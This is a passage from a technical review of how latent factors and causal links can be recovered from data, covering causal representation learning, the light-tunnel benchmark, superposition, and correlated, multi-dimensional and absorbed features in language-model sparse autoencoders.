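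Two newer methods don't directly penalise dependence. One, by Jung and colleagues, exchanges random subsets of latents between two images and trains the encoder so that the decoded results look realistic and match the exchanged latents. On the standard dataset of three-dimensional shapes, whose factors are independent, its DCI score was 0.837, compared with 0.723 for DisDiff, which uses the same encoder and decoder but penalises mutual information between latents. A high score therefore doesn't require an explicit penalty on dependence, even when the factors are independent.

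Independence may still influence this method indirectly. Swapping two people's foot lengths may produce odd results, because tall people rarely have small feet. Swapping their disproportion scores instead produces ordinary people, because recombining independent latents does not change the overall distribution. A test for realism could therefore also favour size and disproportion as latents, at least when the correlation is strong.

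*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* replaces independence with two conditions. The factors must change the data in perpendicular directions, and every combination of their values must be possible. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer prove that these conditions, along with some technical ones, identify the factors even when they are dependent. They illustrate the second condition with altitude and temperature, which are correlated in nature but can still occur in unusual combinations, such as in a heated room on a mountain.

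The researchers trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, using networks that can model any smooth distribution. Without the perpendicularity condition, the models fitted the data well but didn't recover the factors, whether or not these were independent. Models trained with it often came close to perfect recovery, about equally well for independent and dependent factors. For dependent factors, the models learned the prior instead of assuming independence, so Proposition 1 didn't apply. The researchers measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient. A second measure, which is zero only when the factors are fully separated, gave consistent results.

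Like Wang and Jordan's proof, this proof requires the factors to have limited ranges, because if they followed a full bell curve, size and disproportion would also meet both conditions. With a correlation of 0.8, though, very few people fall in the corners that distinguish the two codes. The artificial data were also designed to meet the perpendicularity condition, and real images may not meet it.

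*Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) notes that even when models are trained with a label for each attribute, forcing the representations of correlated attributes to be independent loses information about the attributes. In the bell-curve example, the two independent linear latents closest to height and foot length each have a correlation of only 0.89 with their factor, so each misses about a fifth of that factor's variation.

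The paper builds on an alternative that requires latents to be independent only once an attribute is known. Separate latents for height and foot length meet this condition and pass the similar test that Almudévar and Ortega propose. But one label can cover several unlabelled subtypes, which may be correlated with other attributes, so the paper's method looks for the subtypes by clustering the representations. If a cluster mixes subtypes, the next round of training can blur the boundaries between them, which makes the following round's clusters worse.

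## Whether causal links between latent factors can be recovered

Beyazıt and colleagues drew the arrows between their features by hand. Researchers in causal representation learning instead try to infer the latent factors and the causal links between them at the same time, from data such as images, text or measurements.

### Independence in the noise

A linear structural causal model over a list of latents z has the form

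z = Az + noise

Each entry of the matrix A gives the direct effect of one latent on another, and is zero where there is no arrow. The arrows can't form a loop, and the noise terms are independent of one another. In the bell-curve example, where height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8, one such model is

height = n₁
foot length = 0.8 × height + 0.6 × n₂

Rearranging the general equation gives z = (I − A)⁻¹ × noise, where I is the identity matrix, so every latent is a weighted sum of independent noise terms. Causal models therefore still assume independence, but of the noise terms rather than the features.

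The noise terms can also serve as a representation. Here n₂ is the part of foot length that height doesn't predict, and a decoder could produce every photograph from n₁ and n₂. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) call this the "spurious ICA solution". It fits ordinary observations as well as height and foot length do, and it needs no arrows between its variables. In their view, causal variables differ from such alternatives in being the ones that interventions act on.

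### Why observation is not enough

Even direct measurements of height and foot length wouldn't reveal the arrow between them. Three models fit the same data:

| Model | Equations | Average height if we set foot length to 1 | Average foot length if we set height to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height affects foot length | foot length = 0.8 × height + 0.6 × noise | 0 | 0.8 |
| Foot length affects height | height = 0.8 × foot length + 0.6 × noise | 0.8 | 0 |
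| A common cause c affects both | each = 0.89 × c + 0.45 × its own noise | 0 | 0 |

With bell-curve noise, all three models generate the same combinations of foot size and height in the same proportions. In each model, people whose feet are one unit larger than average are, on average, 0.8 units taller than average. The models differ only in their results under the two interventions.

Wang and Jordan think causal links generally can't be established without substantial knowledge of the causal structure. But Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that which measured variables cause which can be determined from observational data if the relations are linear, the noise is not Gaussian and no common cause is left unmeasured.

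The problem is harder when the variables are latent, because an intervention must also rule out rival representations. If an intervention lengthens everyone's feet a little but leaves their dependence on height intact, only n₂ changes, so a model with the noise terms as its latents explains the new data as simply as one with height and foot length. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, for example by giving everyone a random foot length unrelated to their height. Height and foot length then become independent, but n₁ and n₂, calculated by the old formula, now have a correlation of −0.62. A model with no arrow between n₁ and n₂ can't explain that as a change to one latent alone.

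### Learning the graph from labels

Locatello and colleagues' impossibility theorem means that every method needs more than unlabelled images and the assumption that the factors are independent. *CausalVAE* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses labels for the factors and learns which factors cause which. Its encoder estimates the independent noise terms from an image, and a causal layer turns them into dependent latents using the linear equation. Another layer recomputes each latent from its causes, so changing a cause also changes its effects. The decoder then generates the image.

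The labels set the prior for each latent, which ties it to a named factor. They also help to determine A, because training adjusts A until each label can be predicted from the labels of its causes. A further constraint rules out loops.

When Yang and colleagues changed the latent for the pendulum's angle in drawings of a pendulum, a light and a shadow, the shadow moved as physics requires. In photographs of faces, changing the smile latent also changed the mouth, but changing the mouth latent didn't change the smile. The learned graph for the faces quickly approached the one the researchers considered correct.

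Labels account for most of the match between latents and factors. On a measure of the information they share, CausalVAE scored 95.1% on the pendulum images, and a model with labels but no causal layer scored 93.8%. A reduced version of CausalVAE without labels scored 21.2%. On pictures of water flowing from a container, the model with labels but no causal layer scored slightly higher than CausalVAE, 75.5% to 72.1%.

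The direction of the arrows is less certain. For height and foot length, a linear version of the label-fitting step has a total squared error of 1.36 whichever way the arrow points, with 1 from the variable without a cause and 0.36 from the other. Choosing a direction then requires other assumptions. The face experiment can't establish that the arrows are causal, because nobody intervened on the people in the photographs.

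### Learning the graph from interventions

Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, use several datasets instead of labels. One contains ordinary observations, and each of the others comes from an intervention on one latent. The researcher must know which dataset is the ordinary one, but needn't know which latent each intervention targeted. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

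1. The data are X = f(Z), where f is differentiable, gives different data for different latents, and embeds the latent space smoothly in the space of the data.
2. The latents follow Z = AZ + D^(1/2)ε, where the arrows in A form no loops, D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and the entries of ε are independent standard Gaussians.
3. Each intervention changes the equation of a single latent. It is perfect, and it may also change the mean and variance of that latent's noise.
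4. At least one intervention targets every latent.

Under these assumptions, any model of this kind that produces the same distributions of X as the true model has the same number of latents, and its latents match the true ones except for their order and scale. Its graph therefore also matches the true graph, except for the labelling of the nodes.

The proof compares how probable an image is with and without an intervention. Because f is the same in both datasets, the distortion it introduces cancels out of the ratio. Suppose an intervention doubles the spread of height. The logarithm of the ratio is then

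constant + ⅜ × height²

so images with the same ratio show people equally far from average height, however complicated f is. Any rival representation has to reproduce these sets of images. If another intervention redraws foot length from a standard bell curve, the logarithm is

constant − ½ × (foot length)² + ½ × ((foot length − 0.8 × height) / 0.6)²

This expression involves two directions in the latent space, foot length and its old noise term. In general, apart from any shift in the mean, the log-ratio is a quadratic function of at most two directions, and of only one if the target has no causes. Buchholz and colleagues start with the latents that have no causes and work from causes to effects, proving that these patterns determine f up to a linear transformation. An earlier result for linear mixing then leaves only the order and scale of the latents undetermined.

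The assumptions are hard to relax. With fewer interventions than latents, the guarantee fails. If the interventions are imperfect, the data may reveal only which latents are ancestors of which others. If every intervention changes only the noise, any causal graph fits, as in the example of slightly longer feet. Assuming independent noise also rules out common causes that are not among the latents, so if body build affects both height and foot length, it must be included as one.

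To apply the theorem, Buchholz and colleagues train a network to tell ordinary examples from examples with an intervention. The network's last layer has the form of the log-ratio, so learning this distinction should also recover the latents and the graph. On artificial data with five latents and 100 observed dimensions, the mean correlation coefficient was 0.99, and the learned graph averaged one error. On simple pictures of five balls, whose ten coordinates were the latents, the coefficient was 0.94, and the graph averaged two errors. In both tests, the researchers generated the latents from the model the theorem assumes.

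von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the linear and Gaussian assumptions but require more data. They assume that the number of latents is known, and that there are two different perfect interventions on each latent, in datasets known to form a pair. Dividing the two probabilities cancels everything except a function of the targeted latent. For two latents, one intervention on each is enough, given ordinary observations and a condition that excludes finely tuned coincidences. In Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, the number of latents can also be unknown, though their results concern the graph in a particular class of measurement models. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) allows interventions that hit several latents at once, but assumes linear mixing.

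Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that even when the causal links are recovered, the representation can't predict the exact outcome of an intervention, because the scale of each latent is arbitrary. Rescaling the latents doesn't change the strength of each causal link, though, if strength is measured in terms of information.

### Several views and time series

Different instruments may record different subsets of the same factors. If a camera and a thermometer both respond to temperature but only the camera responds to colour, a method can look for what the two records share. A multiview method by Yao and colleagues is guaranteed to recover the shared factors as a block, but not necessarily to separate them or find the causal links between them.

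Time series offer another kind of evidence, because causes come before their effects. The CITRIS method assumes that each factor depends only on the previous time step and that factors don't affect one another within a step. It also requires a record of which factor, if any, underwent an intervention at each step.

### The light-tunnel test

Researchers usually test these methods on artificial data that fit the methods' assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical device instead. Their light tunnel is a long chamber with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters, several sensors and a camera. The researchers set the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters, so they know the five true factors behind every image.

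In this simple physical system, the filters dim the light by an amount that depends mainly on the difference between their angles, and reflections at the edge of the picture reveal each filter's angle. An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five inputs from the images, so the images contained the necessary information.

Gamella and colleagues tested the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, the multiview method and CITRIS. For the contrastive method, they drew the inputs from a linear Gaussian causal model and collected 10,000 images in each of six settings, one without interventions and one for an intervention on each input. They also repeated every test with a simulator, in which a small network drew noise-free images from the same inputs. These are the averages over five training runs:

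| Method and measure | Ideal | Real images | Simulated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: factor recovery | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: match with the right factor | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: strongest match with a wrong factor | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method nearly worked on the simulated images, but on the real ones the graphs it found differed greatly across the five runs. The inputs behind both sets of images followed the same causal model, so the researchers attribute the failure to noise in the real images. The light source flickers, the sensors add errors, and the filter angles change the strength of both effects. Buchholz and colleagues' theory can be extended to independent noise added to the data, but this noise doesn't have that form, and their software assumes there is no noise.

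The multiview method recovered the three colours from the camera and a set of light sensors. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though those sensors report the angles almost directly. Its camera network had not picked up the angles. The multiview method and CITRIS did about as badly on simulated images as on real ones, so noise can't be the main reason they failed. Gamella and colleagues searched widely for good settings and had help from the developers of the contrastive and multiview methods, but they can't rule out problems with network design or too little data. They also left out a model-selection step used in the original CITRIS experiments, because it requires the true factors.

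The test covers only part of the theory because the researchers themselves chose the causal links between the inputs. The results therefore concern how latents produce images, not whether real factors follow a linear Gaussian model or any other. A method that passes the test could still fail elsewhere. Gamella and colleagues revised the paper after discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, clarifying that different inputs do produce different images and correcting a statement about the score for the multiview method.

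### Progress since the test

*CDFM* (2026) has had more success with the light tunnel, on an easier problem. It presents a model trained on artificial causal systems, and reports strong results when the model infers the graph between the tunnel's measured variables, which it doesn't have to discover in images. This suggests that finding the right latents is a large part of the difficulty, although the two tests use different variables and can't isolate the cause.

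Causal links have also been recovered from images, though the images were simulated. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) uses 10,000 pictures of a seesaw, with four latents that represent events such as whether a ball is visible. The method recovered the causal graph exactly.

*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of interventions more directly. The method starts with labelled factors and an unknown graph. It sets factors to known values, which also gives each latent a meaningful scale, and chooses interventions that should determine the direction of the remaining links. In a simulated domino scene, adding either 1,800 or 3,600 records from interventions recovered the true graph, while adding the same number of observations left six links without a direction. The method made the fewest graph errors on six of eight tasks, and an earlier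 method did better on the other two.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) built *CausalVerse*, a benchmark of about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos of simulated scenes, from falling objects to traffic, whose causes are known. They conclude that methods for recovering causal links are still hard to apply in practice, particularly to complex scenes.

### Causal graphs over language-model features

Language models have far more features than a light tunnel has inputs. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, found that one earlier method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions and another couldn't go beyond 16. Their own method uses a linear model, which reached 1,024 dimensions on artificial data with a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.9:

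z_t = Σ B_τ z_(t−τ) + M z_t + noise

Here z_t lists the features active at word or word fragment t. The matrices B_τ describe the effects of earlier text, and M describes links between features at the same position. Song and colleagues prove that the latents and graph are identifiable without interventions if, among other conditions, the links are sparse, the past affects the latents in varied enough ways, and directly linked features have different causes in the earlier text.

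The model was trained on activations from Pythia-160m, a small language model, over 50 million tokens, or pieces of text. In legal documents, it linked a feature for "appeals" to a later one for "affirmed". The score for such a link is the coefficient for the expected pair divided by the spread of all the coefficients. The legal link scored 19.95, against 0.54 for a regression on ordinary sparse-autoencoder features. The scores were 8.63 against 0.94 for patterns in XML code, and 2.66 against 0.74 for patterns in emails.

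A high score means a link stands out, which is useful to a reader, but it doesn't establish that one feature causes the other. Court reports follow a standard format, so the type of document could make both words likely without either feature acting on the other. The theory assumes that any such common cause is itself one of the latents. The proof also assumes that a linear map can recover the latents exactly from the activations. That assumption fits a version with 768 features, the size of the model's activations, but most of the examples come from a version with 3,072.

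In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learned graphs of the links between sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 Medium. They used 300 questions from each of three reasoning tests and kept the 64 most frequently active features. Each graph had 226 to 260 arrows. On a measure that caps very large ratios, features with many outgoing arrows had 5.65 times the effect of randomly chosen features.

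But the researchers calculated these effects inside the fitted graph, by setting a feature to zero and using the graph's coefficients to work out what would happen to its neighbours. They didn't change anything in GPT-2. Random features often have no outgoing arrows and therefore no effect under this calculation, so a high ratio is almost guaranteed. The autoencoder's training also penalised correlations between features, which may have weakened some of the dependencies the graph was meant to capture. Researchers can test the links directly by changing a feature in GPT-2's activations and measuring what happens to later features.

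*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) tests a new method on a smaller problem where the true causal graph is known. The latent features are the background, condition and ending of each story. The new method recovered the graph more accurately than an earlier one, but the paper calls for broader evaluation before recommending either.

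## Correlated features in language models

A causal graph over a language model's features is useful only if the features are the right ones. Most researchers look for them with sparse autoencoders. Critics object that these tools treat features as independent, although language is full of dependencies. If the critics are right, a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct a network's activations accurately and still mislead researchers about them.

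### Superposition

A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. An n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because nearly perpendicular directions still overlap, activating one feature looks like slightly activating others, an effect called interference.

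Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features x and rebuild it:

h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h has fewer dimensions than x, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When five features were always active and h had two dimensions, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon.

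A network can represent two features in one dimension by giving one a weight of 1 and the other a weight of −1. If only the first is active, h is 1 and the outputs are 1 and −1, which ReLU turns into the correct answer, 1 and 0. If both are equally active, they cancel and the network loses both. Independent features that are each active 5% of the time are active together only 0.25% of the time. The standard account of superposition therefore treats features as sparse and uncorrelated, and interference as noise for the network to filter out.

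If the two features always occurred together, the same arrangement would fail every time. Elhage and colleagues expected many real features to be correlated, and also tested features that switch on together. The network placed these at right angles if it had room and side by side if it didn't. When the features were active more often, it merged a pair a and b into (a + b)/√2 and dropped (a − b)/√2. If a and b were height and foot length, the network would keep overall size but lose whether the feet were large or small for the person's height.

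### Overlap that helps

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that the standard account is incomplete for real text. To test it they needed features that were known in advance but had realistic correlations, so they used words:

1. Take the 10,000 most frequent words in a large collection of Wikipedia text, leaving out common function words.
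2. Group the text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs, and record which of the words appear in each block as a list of zeros and ones.
3. Train a network like the one above to compress these lists and rebuild them.

The rebuilt value of feature i, whose direction is wᵢ, has two main parts:

f̂ᵢ = ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal from the feature itself. The sum over all other features j is the interference. In the standard account, the network should keep this sum small or remove it with ReLU and a negative offset bᵢ.

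Interference can also help when features are correlated, as height and foot length are. Suppose both are measured from their averages, scaled to a variance of 1, and stored in one dimension with a weight of 0.71 each. Without ReLU or an offset, the rebuilt height is half the height (the signal) plus half the foot length (the interference). The signal alone would explain 75% of the variation in height. Adding the interference raises this to 90% if the two features have a correlation of 0.8, because foot length is then evidence about height, but lowers it to 50% if they are independent. Prieto and colleagues call the helpful kind constructive interference.

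Constructive interference also needs smaller weights than filtering out noise does. Filtering requires each feature's direction to have a squared length of about 1, which adds up to about 10,000 for 10,000 words. A linear network that projects the data onto its 1,000 main directions of variation needs a total of only 1,000. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours constructive interference, as does strong compression.

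The experiments largely matched this prediction. When the network compressed the 10,000 words into 200 dimensions, words with related meanings clustered clearly. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but reappeared with weight decay. In a simpler test with 12 features whose correlations ran in a circle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, as in the standard account, and with 12 it gave each feature its own dimension.

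The two mechanisms can work on the same word. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reconstructed it. In 81% of the test examples that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", ReLU and the negative offset suppressed the false signal. But constructive interference was not the main mechanism for most words. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder.

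### Why the months form a circle

The directions for the twelve months lay roughly on a circle in calendar order. The word "January" appears near "February" and "December" more often than near "August". Principal component analysis applied directly to the word lists produced the same circle. The direction for "Christmas" lay near the one for "December", so "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". When a block mentioned all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled out.

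*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) derives the circle from a symmetry in the text. How often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them, so moving every month forward by one leaves the statistics unchanged. The principal components of a table of these statistics are sine and cosine waves over the months, and the pair that completes one cycle per year places the months on a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries, including those that relate musical chords.

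The circle survived even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months. They prove that this robustness arises when a hidden variable controls how often words appear together. The time of year could be this variable, since it also affects how often words such as "snow" and "harvest" appear near each month. It would be a common cause, like body build in the height example.

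Circles can also form when the inputs are uncorrelated. Networks trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, arrange numbers in circles even though the numbers are uncorrelated in the training data. Prieto and colleagues explain that these networks need sines and cosines for the calculation. They also found that a network trained to determine which of two cities lies further north or west learned coordinates for the cities, although no pair of cities was correlated in the data. A reader who finds a circle therefore still has to check whether it reflects what occurs together in text or what the network has to compute.

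### Features with more than one dimension

No single month latent shows the circle, so it may be better to treat the whole circle as one feature. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when a feature needs several dimensions. They allow any rotation and shift of the feature f, then divide its coordinates into two parts, a and b. The feature is reducible if some choice of rotation and shift meets either of two conditions:

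- The parts are independent.
- The distribution is a mixture of pieces that don't overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. The example is a set of dog breeds in which only one can be present at a time.

A feature that meets neither condition, whatever the rotation, is irreducible.

The definition includes independence because people could otherwise combine any two features and call the result one two-dimensional feature. If a and b are independent, describing them together adds nothing, but if they are dependent under every rotation, describing them separately always leaves something out. Engels and colleagues thus use independence to decide whether a and b are one feature or two. Their version of the superposition hypothesis allows dependence within a feature but assumes independence between features.

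If twelve equally likely months are evenly spaced on a circle, their horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated but still dependent. For example, a month at the far right must be halfway up. Rotating the circle changes the mutual information between the coordinates, but never brings it below 1.58 bits. Engels and colleagues call this minimum the separability index.

The definition is less satisfying for height and foot length. If the two follow a joint bell curve, the pair is reducible to size and disproportion, which are not the features most people would name.

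To find irreducible features, the researchers started from ordinary sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many latents whose directions are similar, so the researchers grouped such latents and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this revealed circles for days, months and years, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups on a combined score for irreducibility. In Mistral 7B, it revealed circles for days and months.

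Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. In the early layers, changing only the position on the circle affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it. The researchers found few other interpretable features of this kind and could not say whether more exist. They also had to replace the strict definition with scores, because real features rarely meet it exactly.

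### Independence across positions

Dependence between features is different from dependence across positions in a text. Features are dependent on each other when, for example, a "December" feature and a "Christmas" feature tend to be active at the same token. A single feature can also be dependent across positions, as when a feature for legal writing is active at one token and again at the next. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about dependence across positions.

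They start from the training loss of a sparse autoencoder, which adds a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty R(z_t) at every position t. Minimising such a loss is equivalent to finding the most probable latents under a prior, and a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities:

P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ Π exp(−λ R(z_t))

The product has one factor for each position, so the prior treats positions as independent. The penalty for a legal-writing feature is the same whether it is active on 100 consecutive tokens or on 100 tokens scattered across unrelated documents.

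The penalty R determines whether the prior also treats features at the same position as independent. If R is the total size of the latents, each factor splits again into one term per latent, so the features are independent too. If the autoencoder instead keeps only the K largest latents, the positions are still independent, but the features are not, because whether one latent is kept depends on the sizes of the others.

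Real activations don't fit this prior. Lubana and colleagues measured how much of a token's activation they could write as a weighted sum of the activations before it. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance, while 500 random directions would capture only about 22% of an unrelated vector in a space of 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B. The activations also occupied more dimensions later in a text, but under the prior, the number of active features would stay the same throughout. Lubana and colleagues prove that if the limit on active latents is too low for the data, an accurate autoencoder must give different sets of latents to some neighbouring activations. They connect this to feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broader one.

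### Separating predictable from new information

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that the context can predict and a part that is new:

1. Convert the activations into latents with a linear map followed by ReLU.
2. Use attention to form a weighted average of the latents at earlier tokens. The current activation determines the weights. This average is the predictable part.
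3. Subtract the reconstruction of the predictable part from the current activation.
4. Encode what remains with a sparse autoencoder, which gives the new part.

Training rewards the two parts for reconstructing the activation together, but the sparsity penalty applies only to the new part. The method still assumes that the new parts are independent across positions, which Lubana and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong too. It also doesn't model the links between particular features.

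They trained the method on a billion tokens' worth of activations from Gemma-2-2B. It reconstructed them about as well as standard sparse autoencoders, and explained 73% to 79% of the variance in stories, web text and code. They then tested it on several kinds of text:

- In 50 artificial stories, the predictable parts of two tokens were much more similar if the tokens belonged to the same event. The codes from standard autoencoders hardly showed this.
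- In sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" turns out to be a verb, the predictable part grouped the words according to the correct reading. Standard codes followed the misleading one.
- In conversations, the predictable part separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly over time.

The smoothness is weak evidence, because averaging over earlier tokens makes almost any signal smoother. A more demanding test used random walks on a small network of words, which the model could learn only from context. The predictable part recovered the network's layout. Replacing it with the code for another word shifted the model's predictions as expected for four of nine words, while the same change to the other codes worked for none. This suggests the method captures information the model uses, though not reliably.

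One drawback of the method is that, during training, the new part sometimes accounts for so much of the activation that the predictable part becomes useless. This happened often with Llama models until the researchers changed how the autoencoder limits its active latents. In a late layer of Llama, the predictable part never became dominant, and Lubana and colleagues suggest that ordinary sparse autoencoders may suit such layers better. The predictable part also has many latents active at once, which makes them harder to interpret individually.

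### One timescale per feature

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, add memory to each feature instead of an attention module. If a_j is the sparse activation of feature j at the current token, the decoder uses a running average h_j:

h_j(t) = λ_j × h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) × a_j(t)

Each feature has a persistence λ_j that is learned during training. At a persistence of 0.9, about 35% of a past activation's contribution remains after ten tokens, while at 0.1, only 10% remains after one. In Gemma-2-2B, a feature for cosmology had a persistence of 0.92, and one for the phrase "all of" had a persistence near zero.

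Luo and colleagues compared three methods, using 16,384 latents and the same amount of training data for each. The explanation score measures how well a short description, written by another language model, predicts when a latent is active:

| Method | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B | Explanation score, Pythia / Gemma | Parameters for Gemma (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
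| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.91 / 0.87 | 75.5 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis (new part scored) | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 1,111.6 |
| Persistent sparse autoencoder | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 75.5 |

Temporal Feature Analysis did worse here than in its developers' tests, which used different settings. The persistent version matched the standard one on reconstruction, and its latents were no easier to explain overall, but it was better at tracking the subject of a text. On Gemma, a simple classifier using only the slowest 1% of features scored 0.80 at identifying the current subject, where 0.5 is chance. A random 1% of features scored 0.56, and all the features of a standard autoencoder scored 0.79.

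This design models dependence across positions but has no links between features. Related features still formed groups, for example around sport, clinical studies or family. When one document followed another, the features that usually occur with a given feature were more active if both documents had the same subject, and the difference lasted for up to 256 tokens.

The researchers then modelled the interactions explicitly by using each feature's past activation to correct the later reconstructions of a fixed, standard sparse autoencoder. The correction could act along the feature's own direction and those of eight other features. Linking a feature to the eight that most often occurred near it helped only slightly more than linking it to random features whose directions overlapped with its own to the same degree. Linking it to the eight with the most similar directions helped more. Contrary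 to the researchers' expectation, most of the useful past information lay along a feature's own direction.

This counts against the idea that a better model of language must include a graph of features. But the experiment measured only reconstruction, which Luo and colleagues say may be a weak signal. A link from "December" to "Christmas" might help a person understand a text even if it barely improves reconstruction, since the activation at "Christmas" already contains most of the information needed to reconstruct it.

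### Can a simple prior recover dependent features?

Defenders of sparse autoencoders can similarly argue that the prior doesn't force the latents to be independent, because the data also influence them. A language model's activation at each token already carries information about the context, so an autoencoder that reads one token at a time can still detect a feature that lasts for a paragraph. Luo and colleagues found such persistence in standard autoencoders, and adding a feature's activation from the previous token removed less than 1% of the remaining reconstruction error. The circles of days and months also came from standard autoencoders, although the researchers had to group the latents to see them.

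A large dataset helps because it includes the rare cases where one correlated feature occurs without the other. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) cites an argument that sparse coding can in principle recover features in superposition, but reports a gap between this theory and practice. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers two possible reasons. The guarantees of recovery require conditions on the dictionary, such as directions that don't overlap too much, and it is unclear whether trained autoencoders meet them. The usual encoder may also be too simple to find the best sparse code even when the dictionary is correct, and more data wouldn't fix that.

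If networks place correlated features close together, as Prieto and colleagues found, the overlap condition is harder to meet. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports, from tests on handwritten digits, that standard designs implicitly rely on nearly perpendicular directions and have trouble extracting correlated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reliably separating features that always occur together requires assumptions beyond reconstruction.

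Larger autoencoders may not help either. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that an autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by covering a common circle with more and more latents, which leaves fewer for rare features. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real language models. The problem did not occur with artificial shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the centre. The circles in GPT-2 vary in this way too, because a feature's strength changes the radius, so the problem may be milder in practice.

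## Broad and narrow features in sparse autoencoders

Any text about a dog is also about an animal. In a table for these two features, like the one for height and foot length, the cell for "dog but not animal" would always be empty. People easily treat "animal" and "dog" as two features, one broad and one narrow, but sparse autoencoders often fail to learn both. The failure could reflect how language models store information, or it could be a side effect of how researchers train the autoencoders.

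### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Splitting happens when several narrow latents replace a broad one as the autoencoder gets larger. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, cites the example of a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger autoencoder, separate latents for base64 digits and letters replaced it.

In absorption, the broad latent remains but stays off when a certain narrow latent is on. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not respond to "short" if "short" has its own latent. David Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024.

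Hedging happens when an autoencoder has too few latents. One latent then tracks a feature together with part of a related feature that has no latent of its own.

| | Active on a text about a dog | Active on a text about a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | "animal" and "dog" | "animal" |
| Splitting | "dog" | "cat" |
| Absorption | "dog", whose direction now includes "animal" | "animal" |
| Hedging | "animal", whose direction now includes some of "dog" | the same latent, with a small error |

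Absorption is the easiest of these to overlook. The "animal" label seems right to someone who sees the latent activate on texts about cats, horses and birds, but anyone who uses the latent to find texts about animals will miss those about dogs.

### Why absorption saves activity

Suppose that "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that both features have a strength of 1 in every text about a dog. With separate latents, each has an activity of 1, so the L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the activities, is 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can produce the same vector with an activity of √2, or about 1.41. If 10% of texts are about animals, including 2% about dogs, absorption lowers the average total activity from 0.12 to 0.108 without making the reconstruction worse.

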